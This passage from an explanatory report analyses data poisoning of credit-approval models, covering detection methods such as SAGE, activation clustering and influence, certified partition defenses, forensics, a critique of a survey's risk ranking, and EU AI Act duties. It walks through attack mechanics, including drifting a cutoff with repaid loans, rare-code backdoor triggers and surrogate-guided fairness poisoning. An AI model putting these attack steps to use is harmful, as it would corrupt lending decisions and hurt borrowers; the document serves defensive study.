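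*SAGE*, published in October 2026, starts from a few images that experts have identified as clean or poisoned and looks for others that resemble them. It uses a network trained on a separate image collection to place similar images close together. The training splits each batch into reference and query images, predicts each query's class from the references most similar to it, and adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong.

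To clean a training set, the method compares every picture with the verified ones and calculates

poison score = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity between the picture being scored and verified picture j, and gⱼ is 1 if picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. τ controls how much more the closest matches count. The method deletes any picture that scores 0.5 or more.

The main experiments used 22 verified pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisoned ones. Suppose τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all the clean pictures. Its score is 0.85, so the method deletes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7 instead, its score would be 0.42 and the method would keep it.

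The experiments covered three attacks on single target pictures: feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching (the Witches' Brew method). Each used 500 poisoned pictures out of 50,000. The ranges cover three limits on how much the attacker could change a picture:

| Attack | Success before cleaning | Success after cleaning | Pictures deleted | Of these, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
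| Feature collision | 15–35% | 0% | 769–995 | 272–505 |
| Bullseye polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 832–858 | 336–358 |
| Gradient matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 827–897 | 331–417 |

The method found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. Building the network took about half an hour on one graphics card, and checking all 50,000 pictures took four minutes.

Accuracy fell by about five points in the gradient-matching tests, but the cleaning may not be the cause. A competing method lost just as much accuracy after deleting only 205 to 242 pictures, too few to explain the drop. The undefended models may have been trained with a different setup.

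Results were weaker elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method found only half of the poisons, though the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack still fell from 30% to 10%. The success rates of four clean-label backdoors fell from 90–94% to 13–46%.

The method needs a poisoned example to start from. Without one, every gⱼ and every score is zero, so nothing gets deleted. In these experiments 1% of the pictures were poisoned, so an inspector who never made mistakes would have to examine about 200 at random to find two poisons. An inspector who missed 86% of poisons would need to examine about 1,400 and might certify several poisons as clean. The experiments don't test how such mistakes affect the results. In a separate comparison, choosing the verified clean pictures at random instead of taking two from each class raised the number of clean pictures deleted from around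 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

The tests cover only images, and a lender couldn't use the same network on a table of loans. But after an investigation has confirmed a few false records, the lender might still use the general idea to search for others like them.

### Checking added records

Alparslan's check for copied records is much simpler, and he tested it on tabular data, including data on credit and card fraud. Before each decision, the software searches the training data for a record whose features are identical to the applicant's. In his experiments, the search found every poisoned copy and raised an alarm for 2% of ordinary cases, or 2,000 alarms per 100,000 ordinary applications. It needs no model or threshold, but it finds only exact copies.

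Honest duplicates are much more common in some data. In one of the two collections in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, 41% of the records were duplicates. A lender whose model has only a few rounded inputs could also have many honest duplicates. The lender could retrain the model without the records that match an applicant's and investigate only if the decision on that applicant changes.

Activation clustering, which did badly at finding false labels on pictures, is meant for groups of records that share something unusual. Normally it groups records by a network's internal numbers, but debt ratios will do for the toy lender. After the attack with the rare purpose code, the seven repaid loans have ratios of 10, 20, 30, 40, 75, 80 and 85:

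1. Split the repaid loans into two groups. The natural split is between 40 and 75.
2. Remove the smaller group and retrain the model. The cutoff is 50 again.
3. Ask the new model about the removed loans. It refuses all three, although their labels say they repaid, so the group is suspicious.

In the clean file, the method would split the repaid loans into 10 and 20 on one side and 30 and 40 on the other. Whichever pair the lender removes, the retrained model still approves that pair, so the method raises no alarm. But a group of honest borrowers who repay despite high debts, such as young doctors, would look just like the poison. If the lender deleted them automatically, it would turn away similar borrowers in future. In the *SAGE* experiments, a version of clustering that simply deletes the smaller group cut one backdoor's success from 91% to 4% but left three others at 89% to 94%.

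The lender could also measure influence, which is how much the model changes when it trains without certain records. Goldblum and colleagues report that influence estimates help find mislabeled records for people to inspect. For added loans, however, strong influence alone is not evidence of an attack. Removing the honest loans at 10, 20 and 30 from the clean file would move the cutoff from 50 to 57.5, a larger shift than the three real loans in the drift attack caused.

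Those loans at 49, 52 and 54 have no false values for any of these checks to find, but a shared origin might reveal them. The lender can group loans linked by the same device, phone number or repayment account, then retrain without each group to see whether the cutoff moves. Families and customers of the same broker will also form groups, so a person has to look into each case. The search requires contact and payment details that the approval model may not use.

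Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that attackers who control both the features and the labels of a few added records can do serious damage even when the defender filters the data.

### Keeping a trail

Tracing an attack after it has happened is called poisoning forensics. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that forensic methods for federated learning usually need gradients saved during training. According to *DebugLM* (2026), tracing a language model's answers back to its training data is expensive and approximate, and becomes unstable when training has several stages. A small credit model is quicker to retrain, so a lender that has kept its old files can often find the cause by experiment.

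Say a lender saves its training file every week and discovers after a year that the model approves anyone with a certain purpose code. It retrains on the file from the middle of the year. If that model has the backdoor, the poison had arrived by then; otherwise it arrived later. By halving the remaining period each time, the lender can find the week in at most six retrainings. Comparing that week's file with the previous one then shows every changed, added or deleted record. Slow drift is harder to trace this way because there is no single week in which the model went wrong.

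Knowing that a record changed is more useful if the lender also knows who changed it. According to Alparslan, NIST recommends access controls, data validation and proof of where data came from, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures to prevent and detect attacks on their data. Alparslan adds that tabular foundation models may read records from a live database when making each decision. Someone could delete a false record afterward, so the lender has to log the data behind every decision as well as the decision itself.

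### Guarantees without finding the poison

Certified defenses limit what poison can do even if nobody finds it. The best-known design is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains, a hash function (a fixed rule that turns each record into a number) assigns each record to one part of the training set. The defender trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote.

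If a lender has 11 such models, and 9 vote to refuse an applicant and 2 to approve, at least 4 models must switch for the applicant to reach the 6 votes needed for the loan. Adding or deleting a record changes only one part of the training data, so it can affect only one model. An attacker therefore can't change the decision by adding or deleting three records, whichever ones they choose.

The guarantee is smaller for edited records. If the hash depends on the whole record, an edit may move the record to another part of the data and so affect two models. Two edits could affect four models, so the guarantee covers only one edit. For label changes, Levine and Feizi offer a version that ignores labels when it divides the data. Each label change then affects only one model, and the lender is safe against three changes.

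Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from. If a file of 100,000 loans, 5,000 of which defaulted, is split into 1,000 parts, each model gets about five defaults. The guarantees can also be small. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added pictures. On CIFAR-10, they could do so against only nine, or 0.018% of the training set.

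These calculations assume that a single false record can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes each model can withstand. If each of the 9 models that refuse the applicant takes at least 5 label changes to flip, then changing 4 votes takes at least 20, and the lender is safe against 19. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts with this method gave median guarantees up to 26.5% larger than splitting it into 1,000 parts without it. The result applies to an idealized kind of neural network with infinitely wide layers.

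*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the voting guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without the poison. The guarantee is only that the decision will be the same as it would have been without the poison, and that decision may still be wrong. Its limit applies to all the poisoned records in the file, including those from earlier rounds, so a borrower who keeps adding them could eventually exceed it.

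### Comparing with an old model

A lender that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Here are the toy lender's cutoffs during the attack with three real loans:

| Retraining | Cutoff | Change from previous model | Change from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Second | 54.25 | 1.85 | 4.25 |
| Third | 55.71 | 1.46 | 5.71 |

If the lender investigates any change of more than 3 points, comparing each model with the previous one never triggers an investigation, but comparing each model with a frozen copy of the original triggers one at the second retraining.

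The test data also have to stay fixed. If the lender tests its third model, which has drifted, on its most recent loans, those at 52 and 54, it looks better than the original because it correctly approves both loans, while the original would have refused them. On a trusted set that includes verified defaults at 53 and 55, the original correctly refuses both and the third model wrongly approves both.

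Such a set is hard to build because of selective labels: the lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves. It can approve a small random sample of applicants just above its cutoff to see who repays, but some will default, and those losses are part of the cost of monitoring.

The frozen model's decisions will also differ from the new one's for reasons other than poisoning, such as a recession or a change in the lender's customers. The lender can keep several old models from different dates to see when the change began, then retrain without the recent records from one broker or region at a time to see where it came from.

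A fixed test set won't reveal a backdoor if none of its applicants carry the trigger, but running the old model alongside the new one on live applications might. The poisoned model would approve an applicant with a debt ratio of 80 who uses the rare purpose code, while a frozen model that predates the poison would refuse the same applicant. That is only one disagreement among perhaps thousands, so the lender has to look at the largest differences between the two models' scores as well as the number of disagreements.

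## Why the instance-level family is ranked highest, and whether the argument holds

Zeng and colleagues rate the systemic risk of label-level poisoning as medium, of feature-level poisoning as high and of instance-level poisoning as very high. They give five reasons for putting instance-level poisoning first:

1. A few added records are enough.
2. The poisoned model costs no more to run than a clean one.
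3. Triggers can be physical objects.
4. Repeated additions make a model drift, and the drift survives retraining.
5. The attacker needs less access to data before it reaches the training set.

They don't explain how these reasons add up to a rating. Their methods section mentions comparing studies by stealth, persistence, efficiency and systemic risk, but it gives no scale or weights. They also rate three kinds of model poisoning, in which a participant in federated learning tampers with the updates it sends:

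| Attack | Stealth | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label-level data poisoning | Medium | Medium |
| Feature-level data poisoning | High | High |
| Instance-level data poisoning | Very high | Very high |
| Model poisoning that changes whole updates | Medium | Medium |
| Model poisoning that changes a few parameters | High | High |
| Model poisoning that plants a backdoor | Very high | Very high |

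The stealth and risk ratings match in every row. This may be a coincidence, or the risk rating may be based on stealth alone. If it is, a tiny attack that nobody notices would rank above a huge one that a lender discovers after a month.

The last row is based partly on Chen and colleagues' attack on LendingClub data, which also fits the definition of feature-level poisoning. The attack could therefore be rated either "high" or "very high".

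### How a false record is supposed to cause systemic harm

Zeng and colleagues argue that automation and feedback amplify small errors. A model's output can trigger another automated step, such as approving a loan or blocking a transfer, with few chances for people to intervene. The results then become new data for the model. An error too small to notice in one decision can affect thousands of decisions and may carry over to the next model.

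Automation multiplies errors from all three families, not only the instance-level one. If a model makes 10,000 decisions a month and poison has changed 0.5% of them, the lender makes 50 wrong decisions a month, whether the cause was a false label, a false debt ratio or an added record.

Feedback can work against the attacker, because some of the bad loans that a poisoned model approves will default and make the next model stricter. Wrongful refusals don't correct themselves this way, because the lender only sees whether approved applicants repay (the selective labels problem). Suppose somebody relabels the toy lender's repaid loan at 40 as a default. The cutoff drops from 50 to 44, and the lender refuses an applicant at 47 who would have repaid. Borrowers just below 44 can still raise the cutoff a little by repaying, but refused applicants can't.

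The main lending risk the survey describes is drift in automated approvals. If the drift is toward approving too many risky loans, feedback from defaults should eventually correct it. The effect of poisoning that makes a lender refuse good customers would probably last longer.

Zeng and colleagues also attribute the same harm to the other two families. In their introduction to data poisoning, they describe an attacker who inverts the default labels on selected old loans so that the model approves risky ones. They also mention decisions that "drift toward misapproval in lending" in their account of feature-level poisoning.

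### Testing the five reasons

Some instance-level attacks need very few records. In Alparslan's tests, one mislabeled copy was usually enough to change a random forest's decision. But the hidden tasks of Salem and colleagues took up about half of the training data. Attacks outside this family can also need few records, as the label-only backdoor of Jha and colleagues shows.

The running cost is the same for all three families, so it can't justify ranking one above the others.

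Physical triggers matter for identity checks, but feature-level poisoning can plant them too. A loan application has no physical equivalent, although an applicant could easily choose a rare purpose code as a trigger.

The evidence that drift survives retraining is weak, because the attacker in Zhan and colleagues' experiment added new poison in every round. A false label or debt ratio can also survive retraining if it stays in the file.

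The point about access is the most convincing, at least for outsiders, who can add records but rarely edit them.

These advantages also belong to different attacks. The attacks that need very few poisoned records change the decision for one applicant or for inputs that carry a trigger. Moving the cutoff for everyone takes far more records. Suppose a lender has 100,000 loans, of which 95,000 were repaid, and sets its cutoff as the toy lender does, from averages of 25 and 75. Adding 100 repaid loans at just under 50 would raise the cutoff by about 0.013 points. Against a large lender, an attacker therefore probably can't shift approvals broadly with only a few poisoned records.

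The instance-level family has the highest rating but the least financial evidence behind it. None of the four instance-level studies in the survey tests an approval model. They cover image classifiers, face recognition, 200 artificial data points and cloud service recommendations. Both label-level studies include financial data (share prices and insurance claims), as does one of the two feature-level studies (gas prices).

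### The case for ranking it first anyway

The best argument for ranking instance-level poisoning highest is that a lender can't shut off the attacker's access. It can revoke an employee's write access or drop a data supplier, but it has to keep accepting applications from strangers. Any applicant could be an attacker, and if they repay a real loan, the record of it contains no false data to detect.

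The damage can also grow while accuracy looks stable. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and drift leads it to approve 200 more bad loans, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. At a loss of $10,000 per loan, that would cost it $2 million. But label flips can also cause damage with little change in accuracy, as they did in the trading experiment by Gallagher and colleagues.

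The very high rating is easier to defend if "automated approvals" includes transfers and identity checks as well as credit. In transfers and identity checks, a successful fake can get a false label immediately, and the attacker pays no interest.

### Unfair decisions behind a steady accuracy

Poisoning can also make a model treat groups of people differently without much change in its accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a small group, and 80 of those 100 would repay. If a poisoned model refuses 24 more of these 80, the approval rate among the 80 falls by 30 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by only 2.4 points. If the model also makes 24 more correct decisions about other people, accuracy doesn't change.

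Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, tested attacks of this kind against men and women in three datasets: one on German borrowers, one on drug users, and COMPAS, which covers reoffending by US defendants. Their attacker trains a surrogate model and looks for people whose predicted outcome differs from the one the attacker wants for their group. The attacker adds copies of their records with the wanted label, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Eventually the model learns that gender is the best predictor of the outcome.

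This is instance-level poisoning in which the attacker chooses labels to match the group, whether or not those labels are true. Relabeling the original records in the same way would be label-level poisoning and might do similar harm.

To measure unfairness, Chan and Tong used the equalized odds difference. For a lender, this means comparing the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay, then among people who would default, and taking the larger gap. They compared their method with an older one, random anchoring, which picks people from each group at random, flips their labels and adds copies. It produces 100 candidate datasets, from which the attacker can choose the one that keeps accuracy highest or the one that does the most harm to fairness. These are some of the results for logistic regression:

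| Attack | Data | Change in accuracy | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Tong's | German credit | −23.5 points | +82.8 points |
| Random anchoring, chosen for unfairness | German credit | −6.5 points | +37.0 points |
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | German credit | +2.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Random anchoring, chosen for accuracy | COMPAS | −0.3 points | +33.6 points |

The COMPAS result is good evidence that high accuracy can hide serious unfairness, but the credit results are much weaker evidence. Across four types of model, the new attack lowered accuracy on the German data by 18.5 to 41 points, which any lender would notice. When random anchoring kept the accuracy of logistic regression high on that data, the fairness gap didn't grow.

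All of these attacks added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, so they don't support the claim about low budgets. An outsider would have to double the size of a lender's dataset to do the same. The models also used gender as an input. A lender that leaves gender out would be harder to attack this way, though other features can partly stand in for it.

It is unclear which group the attack on the German data would hurt. Chan and Tong call the group with more positive labels "advantaged". Only 30% of the labels in that data are positive, which matches the dataset's usual share of bad credit risks, so "positive" probably means a bad risk. If so, the attack would make a lender refuse more people from the "advantaged" group.

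### One lender or the whole system

Financial regulators normally call a risk systemic if it could disrupt the financial system badly enough to harm the wider economy. Zeng and colleagues seem to use the word more loosely, for errors that spread through one institution's automated processes and persist. Their survey excludes broader economic analysis, which they would need to show that an attack is systemic in the regulators' sense.

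Synthetic identity fraud probably cost US lenders billions of dollars in 2016 without disrupting the financial system. To disrupt it, poisoning would have to do far more damage than that, or do it much faster.

An attacker can do more damage by hitting many lenders at once. Good borrowers can go elsewhere if one lender wrongly refuses them, but they may have nowhere to go if 20 lenders make the same mistake. This might happen if the lenders all rely on the same company for data or models.

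The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that this kind of dependence, whether on a small number of pretrained models or on the same sources of training data, may lead institutions to behave alike. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggests that authorities count how many institutions use each model or data source, and how many AI incidents occur at outside suppliers, which could be single points of failure. It lists data and model poisoning among the attacks to record.

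The Financial Stability Board discusses shared models mainly in relation to trading, and it finds little evidence so far that AI has made markets move together. Authorities may not be looking closely enough to see it. In the Board's early 2025 survey, which received 28 responses, only a few respondents collected data on such correlations. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often.

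### A corrupted credit bureau

Suppose 20 lenders buy data from the same credit bureau. Each has 100,000 loans, including 5,000 defaults, and sets its cutoff as the toy lender does. Someone at the bureau adds 20 points to the debt ratios of one in 20 defaulted borrowers, and the lenders retrain on the altered data. At all 20 lenders, the average debt ratio for defaulted loans rises from 75 to 76, which raises the cutoff from 50 to 50.5.

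An outsider who wanted the same result would have to raise the average for repaid loans from 25 to 26. In a single round of retraining, with loans just under 50, this would take about 3,960 repaid loans at each lender:

| | Corrupted bureau | Borrower who repays |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Feature-level | Instance-level |
| Records per lender | 250 changed | About 3,960 added |
| Records at all 20 lenders | 5,000 | About 79,000 |
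| Interest, at $223 a loan | None | About $17.7 million |

Real lenders use different models, so their cutoffs wouldn't all move by the same amount. A lender that trains on its own saved copies of old credit reports would avoid the changes unless it bought the history again. Still, the comparison favors feature-level poisoning by a wide margin.

A bureau could also spread label-level poisoning. If it erased a default, it would send a false label to any lender that uses its data to learn whether refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere.

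Instance-level poisoning can reach many lenders when they share a model. For example, poison in Upstart's training data could affect all the banks and credit unions that use its models. How many lenders an attack reaches depends on where the poison enters, and the attack family alone doesn't determine that.

### A different order for each attacker

The table below ranks the three families for different attackers, with the most serious first. The rankings are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, since no study has compared the three families directly.

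| Attacker | Likelihood | Reach | Persistence | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Instance, feature, label | Feature, instance, label | Instance, feature, label | Instance, feature, label |
| Employee with access to the lender's file | Label, feature, instance | Label, instance, feature | No clear order | Feature, label, instance |
| Data supplier | Feature, label, instance | Feature, label, instance | Feature, label, instance | Feature, label, instance |
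| Model vendor | No clear order | No clear order | No clear order | No clear order |

For an applicant, instance-level poisoning ranks first on almost every criterion, as Zeng and colleagues would expect. The exception is reach, because a false credit history at a bureau can affect more lenders than one loan does. Changing a label through a false claim of identity theft is harder, and the lender can reverse the change after investigating.

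For an employee, changing a label takes the least work and has the largest effect on the toy lender. Relabeling the default at 60 raises the cutoff by 6 points, compared with 3.5 for adding a repaid loan at 60 and 2.5 for adding 20 points to a default's debt ratio. But a false debt ratio is harder to detect if nobody kept the original application. All three changes last until somebody corrects them or rebuilds the file from clean sources.

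For a data supplier, false feature values come first because a supplier mostly provides features. It can also repeat a false value in every delivery, so comparing the lender's file with the supplier's won't reveal it. False labels come second because only some lenders get outcomes from a supplier. Invented records come last because lenders rarely buy complete loan records from outside.

A model vendor can use any of the three families on its own training data, or tamper with the finished model directly, and the result could affect every customer. An attack through a single vendor could therefore be the most serious case, but it gives no reason to rank one family above another.

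The overall order thus depends mainly on who is likely to attack. Instance-level poisoning comes first if applicants are the main threat, label-level if employees are, and feature-level if data suppliers are. The order also depends on how much weight rare attacks are given. Suppose a corrupted bureau would harm each of 20 lenders as much as a malicious applicant would harm one. The applicant's attack would have to be 20 times as likely for the expected losses to be equal. Even then, the bureau's attack would be more systemic because all the losses would come at once.

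The ranking also depends on how the families are defined. Alparslan's copied records and the fairness attacks count as instance-level because the attacker adds records, but they work because of the labels on those records. Classifying attacks by which part of the record is false would move much of the best evidence for instance-level poisoning into the label-level family.

### What EU law requires

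The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, which represents European leasing companies, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. The category covers "natural persons", so a model that assesses only companies falls outside it. It also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. It also covers attacks on pretrained components, which would include a poisoned network from a vendor. It doesn't distinguish between labels, features and added records, or set a number of false records that a model must withstand.

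Article 15 also covers high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. This could apply to a lender whose wrongful refusals keep good borrowers out of its training data.

The article applies less clearly to someone who borrows honestly and repays in order to shift a model. Its general security requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A borrower with a valid loan has permission to use the system, and so does an employee who edits records as part of the job. But the sentence on data poisoning doesn't repeat that limit, so it may cover both.

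These duties won't apply to credit scoring until December 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. The exemption doesn't mention routine retraining, which changes a model's parameters but arguably not its design. A lender might therefore keep retraining an old model for years without having to meet these duties.

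To find an attack on fairness, a lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to. The new European Union regulation also lets developers and users of high-risk systems process specially protected personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

In the meantime, existing EU financial law already requires banks to keep records and report major technology incidents, according to the law firm Linklaters. But complying with those rules won't automatically satisfy the AI Act. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the European Banking Authority found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules in November 2025, but noted that the Act gives banks no special relief from its requirements on data governance and cybersecurity.
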